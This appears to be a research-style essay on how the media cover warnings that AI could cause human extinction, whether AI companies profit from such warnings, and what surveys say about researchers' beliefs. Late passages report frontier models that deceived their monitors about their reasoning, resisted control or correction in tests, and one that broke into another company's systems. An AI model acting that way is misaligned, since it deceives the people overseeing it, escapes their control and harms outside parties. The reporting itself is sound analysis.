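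In an invented example, a user has a 4% chance of liking a calm post about AI and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With likes weighted at 0.5 and replies at 13.5, and ignoring other actions, the post's score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.001, or about 0.03. A post predicting the end of humanity might have only a 2% chance of a like but a 1% chance of a reply, because people want to argue with it. Its score is 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01, or about 0.15, more than four times as high. A reply that calls the prediction nonsense counts as much as one that agrees, so people who reply that they are sick of hearing about AI extinction can help spread the post. Inauthentic accounts can also add reactions.

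*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, tested this kind of ranking on Twitter by comparing the posts the algorithm chose for users with the posts the same users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotional posts and more posts hostile to political opponents. The study concerned politics, so it is only indirect evidence about AI, but a study of AI extinction would need the same comparison, because the chronological timeline shows what people would have seen without the ranking.

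### Why attention falls

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and fades. At first, only specialists care about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that something can be done. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer problem takes over the headlines. The old problem then gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. It still gets more attention than it did before the alarm, partly because the organisations created to deal with it still exist.

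Downs expected this to happen to problems that most people do not suffer from daily, because nothing in their own lives reminds people of them once news coverage drops. Human extinction is an extreme case, because nobody has experienced it. The spring of 2023, the Bletchley summit and the fights over regulation in 2024 fit his stages fairly well.

Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describe a harsher version, the "tech panic cycle". They thought exaggerated fears of generative AI were crowding out reasonable discussion and advised policymakers to wait until the hysteria passed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reached the opposite conclusion about crowding out. In the account of the cycle on the Genetic Literacy Project's site, people get used to a new tool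 and see that the alarmists exaggerated, and the media lose interest. That describes 2024 quite well, but by September 2026 people were far more familiar with chatbots and the subject drew more attention than ever. Downs's version fits this better because it allows for revivals, though it gives no reason to expect one so much larger than the original alarm.

### What researchers found when they counted

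If the media greatly favour extinction stories, these should make up a large share of AI news, but few studies have measured that share. Horvathova, in a dissertation at the London School of Economics, noted that earlier research had examined media coverage of AI in general rather than existential risk specifically. Figures people quote as evidence that the press is obsessed with doom usually cover something broader than existential risk.

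Roe and Perkins collected 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The largest group was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37%). It included Musk's warning of "annihilation" but also a Daily Mail headline about robots taking a quarter of jobs, so the share about extinction must have been smaller. Another 26% explained what AI is or described a new product, and 13% were about its benefits. "Impending danger" made up 47% of the headlines in The Times and 29% in the Daily Mail. This would be surprising if tabloid sensationalism were the main cause, though the sample contained only about 30 Daily Mail headlines.

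The number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 133 in February and 195 in May. Most of that increase came in February, when Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots, before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. At least at first, products seem to have drawn more press attention to AI than warnings did.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Igor Ryazanov and colleagues, covers 5,846 articles published by 18 popular news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. A program labelled each of 49,120 sentences about AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as "warning" or "being at risk". The share of labels that were warnings tripled after the release. The researchers also read 400 sentences that mentioned danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those written before the release and about two-thirds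 of those written after. The share about broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13–16% to 28–31%, depending on which researcher judged them. Some of these may have been about extinction, but concerns about fraud and other specific abuses also drove the overall change.

In the same study, the average number of AI articles rose from 132 a month before ChatGPT to 842 a month after it. The share containing some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, which took the number of such articles from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 a month. So more than four-fifths of the increase came from growth in AI news overall, and less than a fifth from a greater emphasis on danger.

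The best measurement of how often news articles mention existential risk comes from Allaham and colleagues' study of 27 countries. They labelled 1,060 of the reported harms by hand to create categories, then had their language model sort the rest. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 50.6% mentioned harms to society such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% mentioned legal and rights issues such as privacy, and 7.2% mentioned existential risk. Of the six categories they reported, only environmental harm had a smaller share, at 1.9%. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones. The model put about 15% of the hand-labelled harms in a plainly wrong category, so small differences between groups may not mean much.

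| Study | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Articles with any language of danger, after ChatGPT | AI articles on 18 sites | 44.8% |
| Roe and Perkins | "Impending danger", including lost jobs | 671 British headlines | 37% |
| *Setting the AI Agenda* | Long-term risk, including existential | 74 Swedish opinion pieces | 15% |
| Allaham and colleagues | Existential risk | 16,312 articles reporting harms | 7.2% |

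The share is smaller for categories closer to extinction, and smaller still when measured against all AI news. Allaham and colleagues' 7.2%, for example, represents about 1,180 articles, which is 2.8% of the 42,853 AI articles they had collected. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, also found a cautious tone and more emphasis on current effects than on speculative futures.

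These averages cover long periods, however, and can hide short peaks. The sample of British headlines ends on 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement, and Ryazanov and colleagues' sample of articles ends a day later, so both studies missed nearly all the coverage of that year's most famous warning. None of the studies in the table covers September 2026.

### Too much coverage or too little?

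In the week of the extinction statement, CNN complained of a lack of urgency, while Harkness (2023) wrote in UnHerd about "apocalyptic front pages". Both could have been right about the pages they were looking at. Critics who say the media amplified or neglected the subject are comparing the coverage with how much there should have been, or would otherwise have been, and they use very different baselines.

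CNN judged the coverage against the size of the danger. It compared the coverage to the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when newsrooms reported on the virus without conveying how serious it was. If there is a real chance of extinction, almost any amount of coverage looks too small. Bode judged the coverage by its accuracy. He thought the stories were false, and by that standard even one is too many. Both complaints depend on a judgement about AI itself, so counting articles cannot settle either. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained instead that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers", which a newspaper could fix without changing the number of stories it prints.

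Coverage of other subjects provides a baseline that does not depend on anyone's view of the risk. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon found that about 10% of stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets mentioned AI in 2025 and the first half of 2026, against about 2% for climate change. If 2.8% of those AI stories mentioned existential risk, as in Allaham and colleagues' slightly earlier sample, the topic would have appeared in roughly 0.3% of all stories, about a seventh as many as climate change. This estimate is very rough because it combines data from different outlets and years, but it suggests that existential risk was a small part of the news, at least before the summer of 2026.

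Amplification in the strict sense is coverage relative to the number of warnings. Suppose prominent researchers issue 10 warnings one year and newspapers print 100 articles about them, and the next year there are 40 warnings and 400 articles. Coverage has quadrupled, but the press has given each warning no more coverage than before. If the second year also had 10 warnings but produced 400 articles, the press (or something else that affected its interest) must have changed. None of the content analyses counts both warnings and articles. The resignation posts by Leike, Sharma and Coxon come closest to a fair comparison.

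### Why this subject, and why then?

Repetition, cascades and ranking can explain how a warning reaches millions of people within days, and Downs's cycle can explain why most of them have stopped talking about it a year later. They are much less useful for explaining why the warning is about AI rather than an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, which would be just as frightening. Part of the reason is that AI was already getting heavy news coverage on other grounds, as the figures from before and after ChatGPT suggest. But someone still had to link AI to extinction, and editors had to find that person worth quoting.

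The timing is harder still to explain, because editors and platforms had much the same incentives during the lull. Cascades also make timing inherently hard to explain, since small differences at the start can become enormous. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in a 2006 experiment in which more than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs and downloaded the ones they liked. Some of the listeners were divided into eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Hits were bigger in these groups than among people who couldn't see the download counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. If warnings spread in a similar way, some that vanished could have become famous with a little more luck in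 the first few hours.

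## Do AI companies gain from warnings of extinction?

Some of the people who most prominently link AI to extinction run companies that sell AI. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Few companies talk about their products this way, so critics have looked for a commercial explanation. They make at least four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

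### Four claims about who benefits

The boldest claim is that the warnings are deliberate marketing, and that executives talk about extinction because they expect it to bring in customers or investors. This claim is about motive, so it could be true even if the marketing failed.

A milder claim is that the warnings work as advertising even when the speaker is sincere. An investor who hears that a system might wipe out humanity could conclude that it must be extremely capable and pay more for a share of the company. But the investor could also conclude that governments will ban the system or that victims will sue, and pay less.

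Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies get governments to write rules that suit them. In their view, warnings frighten politicians into passing demanding rules, which hurt small rivals most. Suppose safety tests and paperwork cost every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it, because both groups gained when a state banned Sunday alcohol sales. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in 2023, casting some chief executives as the bootleggers.

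According to the distraction claim, journalists and politicians spend time on extinction that they would otherwise have spent on biased software, lost jobs or privacy, so companies escape rules that would cost them money now. The claim holds only if attention is scarce and talk of extinction takes it from those subjects rather than from unrelated ones such as football.

Only the marketing claim requires an executive to have a hidden motive. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make a similar distinction in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* about technical terms such as "hallucination", which encourage people to think of software as a mind. They call such language strategic if institutions reward it and its effects are foreseeable, even when the speaker is sincere. By that standard, an honest warning of extinction could also be strategic.

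### Criti-hype and deep hype

In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology while condemning it. A critic who says that a social media app controls its users' minds is repeating what the company would like advertisers to believe. Someone who warns that a chatbot maker is about to create an all-powerful mind may likewise be repeating what the company would like investors to believe. People with no stake in the industry could end up promoting it in this way. But a warning is criti-hype only if its claim about the technology is inflated, so anyone applying the label must first judge what the technology can do.

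Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints people. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time, so nobody can check it now, and it can attract money for years. Threats help sustain deep hype as much as promises do, because both imply that the technology will change everything. Belsunces Gonçalves calls such threats "wishful worries", a phrase from David Brock, who defined them as "problems that it would be nice to have". One of the paper's examples is Worldcoin, Altman's identity and finance venture, which was supposed to help people live with the AI he was also helping to create.

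But many of the forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes have dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and in 2024 Amodei said it could arrive as early as 2026. People can check forecasts like these within a few years. The paper also wrongly places the Future of Life Institute's pause letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023. The letter came out nearly two months before the testimony, which matters to any account of who started the alarm.

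### The case against the companies

Serazio, a professor of communication, says warnings of extinction help sell AI, "intentional or not", though he accepts that the danger may be real. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He also notes that similar warnings in 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

Ball argues that the industry benefits from having set the terms of the debate. It drew on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and on the difficulty politicians and journalists have in questioning technologists. Companies cultivated the image of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding. He thinks they succeeded so well that they now seem to believe it themselves. If so, their current warnings are sincere, whatever their original motives.

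In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan goes further and calls the shift of attention "neither accidental nor benign". O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn about a terrible technology can present themselves as its only responsible guardians, a role that requires a lot of capital and little regulation. Investors stop asking about profits, because ordinary measures seem irrelevant to a technology described as the last invention humanity will ever need. The usual forecast of AGI in five to 20 years is also convenient, because it is close enough to justify investment now but far enough away to postpone accountability.

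O'Sullivan's best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them and Altman, and he was soon back in charge. O'Sullivan concludes that the company had never been about saving humanity. The episode is good evidence that commercial interests were stronger than the board, but little evidence of why Altman had talked about extinction.

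*Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being* is a more systematic study. Bareis examined chatbot companies' websites, statements by leading technology figures and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Young companies lose money and depend on venture capital, which rewards grand visions, and he argues that visions of paradise and doomsday attract the most attention. He compares the people responsible to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who doesn't care whether what he says is true, but doesn't accuse them of lying. Bareis documents what they said and the attention it got, but he acknowledges that he did not look at investment or share prices, so he only infers that the companies gained financially.

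### Why a benefit does not show a cause

Even if AI companies profit from warnings of extinction, the profit may not explain the warnings. Glaziers, for example, gain from hailstorms without causing them. The social theorist Jon Elster made a similar objection to explanations that cite only who benefits from something. For profit to explain the warnings, it has to lead to more of them. An executive might notice that investors called after a frightening interview, and give more frightening interviews. Or, without anyone noticing the connection, companies that warn might raise more money, outgrow the others and come to dominate the industry.

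If either process were at work, quieter companies should start copying the warnings or fall behind. Several of the largest have done neither. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculation about the future. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, has repeatedly criticised doomsday talk. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI, so he would have reason to welcome talk of extinction if it raised the value of AI companies. Instead, he has argued that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder".

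These people have their own interests. Strict safety rules could reduce Nvidia's chip sales and would have made it harder for Meta to give its models away. Warnings might therefore benefit a company that sells access to the most advanced models and hurt one that sells chips. That is a much narrower theory than the claim that "the AI industry" gains from them.

### When executives warn

If the warnings were deliberate marketing, executives would probably give more of them when they needed money. OpenAI's record doesn't fit this pattern well. Altman signed the extinction statement four months after Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with the company in January 2023. He published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay mostly about coming prosperity, on 23 September 2024, nine days before OpenAI announced that it had raised another $6.6 billion.

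*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares that essay with one Amodei published the following month. Both men acknowledged risks but fitted them into an optimistic story in which AGI is inevitable and companies like theirs are indispensable. Barkett says that reading the essays as signals to investors is "not wrong" but incomplete, because they also help to establish the two men as people entitled to speak for humanity's future. The essays signalled hope, though, rather than fear.

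Altman's warnings are also older than his AI products. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He soon needed to fund OpenAI, however, and Elon Musk, who shared his fear, was among those who pledged money. Warnings of disaster can help raise money from people who want to prevent it, which is different from impressing investors with the power of a product.

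Anthropic's record fits the marketing claim better. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share sale. In September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the whole internet. The company published its prospectus in late October. But Jacob Coxon also resigned in September, when extinction was front-page news, and Amodei would probably have faced questions about it whatever his financial plans.

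Warnings that coincide with fundraising are also easy to find. Suppose a company raises money every six months, and a critic counts any warning within two months before or after a fundraising as suspicious. The suspicious periods cover four months out of every six, so about two-thirds of the company's warnings would look suspicious even if its executives chose the dates at random.

### What Anthropic told investors

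A prospectus is a useful test of the claim that extinction warnings are marketing, because its readers are deciding whether to buy. In its filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But any company that sells shares on Wall Street has to disclose its risks, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Disclosing a danger also makes a company harder to sue later for hiding it. The warning's presence in the filing is therefore equally weak evidence of a sales pitch and of sincerity.

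The length of the risk section is not much better evidence. Anthropic's took up 93 of 335 pages (28%), while its rival SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not seen as a threat to humanity, used 50,400 words.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with controlling its models as ordinary ones. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Nolan, by contrast, called the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Nolan was comparing the filing with those of other companies,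 while Mowshowitz was judging it against the risk of extinction, which he takes very seriously.

A prospectus would be a natural place for Anthropic to use extinction as a sales pitch, but on Mowshowitz's reading the company did nearly the opposite. Cautious lawyers may be part of the reason. The founders' letter to shareholders is closer to what Serazio describes, because it presents AI's danger as a consequence of its power: "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

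Financial journalists seem to have treated extinction as a problem for the share sale. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published in the week of Coxon's resignation, called it "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would word it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had already suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. These were guesses about how investors would react, made before the prospectus came out.

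Lawyers wrote the risk section largely to satisfy regulators, but it still attracted attention. A month before the public filing, TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) reported on an early version, seen by Reuters, that contained about 80 pages of risks.

### What the companies lobbied for

Regulatory capture is easier to check, because companies have to tell politicians what they want. At his Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed that the government license the most capable AI models. This fits the theory well, since licences are a classic way of keeping out competitors. The theory fits less well with TIME's report a month later that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act.

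In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and could have made them liable for disasters. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped to draft it. Bareis notes that the big technology companies lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. Altman and Hassabis had signed the statement, yet their companies opposed a law based on the same fear. But the bill would have done little to hold back small rivals, because it exempted developers of cheaper models, so a company that wanted to shut out start-ups could reasonably have opposed it.

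In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill under consideration, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It did not require model evaluators to be licensed. To block a model, the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this part was badly worded and promised to rewrite it.

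The bill looks like an attempt to replace many state laws with one fairly light national law, which is a common aim of large American companies. A company trying to burden its competitors with paperwork would have written something stricter. The extinction debate may have helped Anthropic by making Congress want a law and giving the company a chance to draft it. If so, Anthropic made use of the alarm, but it could have done this without having raised the alarm for that purpose.

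Critics also disagree about which rules the companies want. O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help them avoid regulation, while Andreessen thinks some executives want regulation that protects them. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions both regulatory capture and calls for "unregulated progress". If strict rules and weak rules both count as evidence of capture, no lobbying record could be evidence against it. To make the claim testable, critics would have to name the company and the rule, and show that the rule would cost the company's rivals more than the company itself.

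### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction claim as an argument that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies keep the discussion on the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. According to the argument, these effects distract people from the harm AI does now. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

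The causal links behind the claim that AI companies gain from extinction warnings are weak. Executives are prominent in the debate, but this is true in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play risks down. The comparison is imperfect because a more dangerous AI might also be more useful, unlike a deadlier cigarette. Companies also respond quickly to present harms that damage their brands. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. That year, OpenAI whistleblowers complained that staff agreements discouraged them from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would be odd if the company wanted to publicise danger. Politicians have also acted on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes in the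 same period that he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic AI risks.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that distraction would be a sensible strategy, since a company that frightens voters about the future is likely to get more regulation today. They concede some trade-offs. Cleaning biased material out of training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing about extinction, so a regulator who worries only about extinction might neglect it.

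As broad evidence that interest in present harms has held steady or grown, they cite Google search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. Much of their other evidence consists of individual examples from 2023 and 2024, some of which a critic can read differently. For example, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as proof that politicians still cared about bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan grants that the order covers such subjects, but points out that its most forceful obligations fell on very large models, including future ones. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither can establish what the order would have contained if nobody had been talking about extinction, which is what the distraction claim depends on. Experiments on whether such talk makes people care less about present harms cover only the public's reaction.

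Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus exists to inform investors. If it omits present harms, that may be because they cost the company little, not because the company discussed extinction instead.

### Advertising without intent

The claim that warnings advertise AI whatever the speaker intends holds up best, partly because it requires the fewest assumptions. It could be true whether executives believe what they say, have fallen for their own story, as Ball suspects, or issue a warning only because the law requires it. It is also plausible for AI, as it wouldn't be for asbestos, because the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous are largely the ones that would make it worth buying.

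It is unclear whether warnings of extinction work as advertising. Serazio himself describes AI as deeply unpopular. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertised uses included organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. In their commercials, companies seem to prefer promoting convenience to warning of extinction. Warnings that help companies raise money might also hurt subscription sales, since the power that may attract investors could put off an office manager who wants technology that won't cause trouble.

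A reputation for caution can also hurt an AI company. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" and make other customers hesitate. The dispute was about limits on use rather than extinction, but it shows that some buyers dislike a supplier that voices concerns about its own product.

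Serazio, Ball, O'Sullivan and Bareis do not measure whether hearing a warning makes anyone more likely to invest in AI or buy it, and Barkett's close reading of two essays cannot measure this either. The net effect could be large, trivial or negative, and could differ between companies. Nor do these writers show that a company that gained from one warning went on to issue more. Without that evidence, they cannot establish that companies issue warnings because they benefit. Researchers could measure a listed AI company's share price in the hours after one of its executives gives a warning, although traders react to plenty of other news.

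## Why do AI researchers and developers warn, and are they heeded?

Many researchers who worry about extinction have no AI company to promote. A simpler explanation for their warnings is that they know a lot about AI and have come to think it dangerous, and that other people sensibly take notice. This explanation requires that the researchers believe their own warnings, that their belief reflects knowledge others lack, and that the public trusts them enough to listen. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A sincere engineer may be no better than a layperson at predicting whether AI will cause extinction, and the public may ignore an engineer who is better at it.

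### What AI researchers believe

Surveys are a good check on sincerity, because anonymous respondents gain neither money nor publicity by claiming to be afraid. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the most quoted one, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in journals. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that, on a related question, 38% saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at everything would turn out extremely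 badly.

Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. One who declined was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already believed in existential risk. If such objections kept sceptics away, the results exaggerate the worry. If researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would still have made up about 23% of all those invited, rather than the reported 38%.

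The survey results are better evidence that researchers are worried than of the exact percentages. In AI Impacts' previous survey, in 2022, the typical respondent also gave 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but 10% when the question specified humans losing control of AI, as Fortune (2026) reported. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different respondents answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap. The gap would also be expected if respondents had no settled estimate and made up a number when asked.

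For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024. They asked questions such as "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, which some people would count as part of the same worry. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

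This survey also had a low response rate. The reported 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5% of those invited finished it, and the analysis used 4,260 responses, or about 4%.

The 5% from one survey is a probability and the 3% from the other is a share of people, so they don't measure the same thing. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Both groups of survey designers also had views of their own. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, while one of their own group, Jack Stilgoe, has argued that talk of existential threats may create a smokescreen for real dangers.

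Researchers were uneasy about AI well before chatbots. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. On average, these experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Two of the groups had attended conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI, so they did not represent the field as a whole. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some may favour this because of cyberattacks or unemployment, so the result does not show that half of them fear extinction.

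Averages also hide wide disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranging from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The figures do not all refer to the same outcome, but that cannot explain a gap of this size. Even people who clearly understand neural networks disagree. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose estimates on the list are 10–20% and 20%.

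### Warnings from inside the companies

Most of the surveyed researchers work at universities, and few have seen the most powerful systems before release, as employees of the frontier labs have. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of these employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

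This request is cautious, since the signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not call for anyone to slow down yet. The statement does not contain the word "extinction", though some of the personal comments beneath it are much blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI models can do, called the recent pace of progress "a shock".

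A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list of signatories on the first day and counted 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fortune reported more than 1,300 by September. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, highlighted the senior executives among them. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, so the signatories were not just junior staff opposing their employers.

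Employees sound more alarmed when they speak confidentially. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. These models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

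Mills's sources gained no fame from speaking and may have risked their jobs, so it is hard to see their warnings as advertising. But "many employees" is imprecise, and employees who are worried about their company have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who are content. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that its staff were worried. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

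There is therefore a strong case that the warnings are sincere, at least among researchers and ordinary employees. Even Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that many people making these claims seem to believe them.

### Do insiders know more?

Ball thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI's future. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. Ball replies that he could have told that story himself without inside knowledge, because it had been in the news. He also doesn't see where Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, got his estimate of at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Ball also thinks that fame in one field gives people unearned authority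 in others. He says Hinton's claims about machine consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and Demis Hassabis's forecasts that AI could eliminate disease dismay drug developers.

The most obvious reason insiders warn is that they see things outsiders cannot. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model that performed noticeably better than its released ones on many internal tasks. People who work with such a model every day know roughly how capable AI will look to the public some months later. If the model deceives its monitors, staff may be the first to find out, or the only people who ever do.

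This kind of knowledge helps in judging some parts of the argument that AI could cause extinction, but hardly helps with others. An employee can report that a model resisted correction in a test, or that it improved much faster than expected. Employees can't observe whether a far more capable successor would try to disempower humanity, because no such system exists yet, and whether governments would stop it in time is a question about politics. Unlike geologists, who can compare a volcano with earlier eruptions, AI researchers have no earlier cases to study, so on these last questions they rely on much the same arguments as everybody else.

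Researchers have a poor record on easier forecasts, though they don't always err in the direction that Ball's complaint about hype would suggest. In the 2022 survey, researchers' combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. When AI Impacts asked again a year later, the date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, so at least one of the two forecasts was badly wrong.

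O'Donovan and colleagues also note that sociologists have found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, who hear the conclusions but not the qualifications. The best-known example is Donald MacKenzie's research on missile guidance, in which the engineers knew how many assumptions lay behind the claimed accuracy. If the same is true of AI, listeners should be suspicious of very confident predictions of either doom or safety.

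### What the published arguments assume

Outsiders can examine any part of the warning that rests on argument instead of inside knowledge. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) did so for the academic literature. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024, found 233 papers, and removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed existential risk. At least two of them read each of the remaining 81 papers. They examined how the papers defined AI, how they estimated the timing and likelihood of disaster, and which social and material conditions they took into account.

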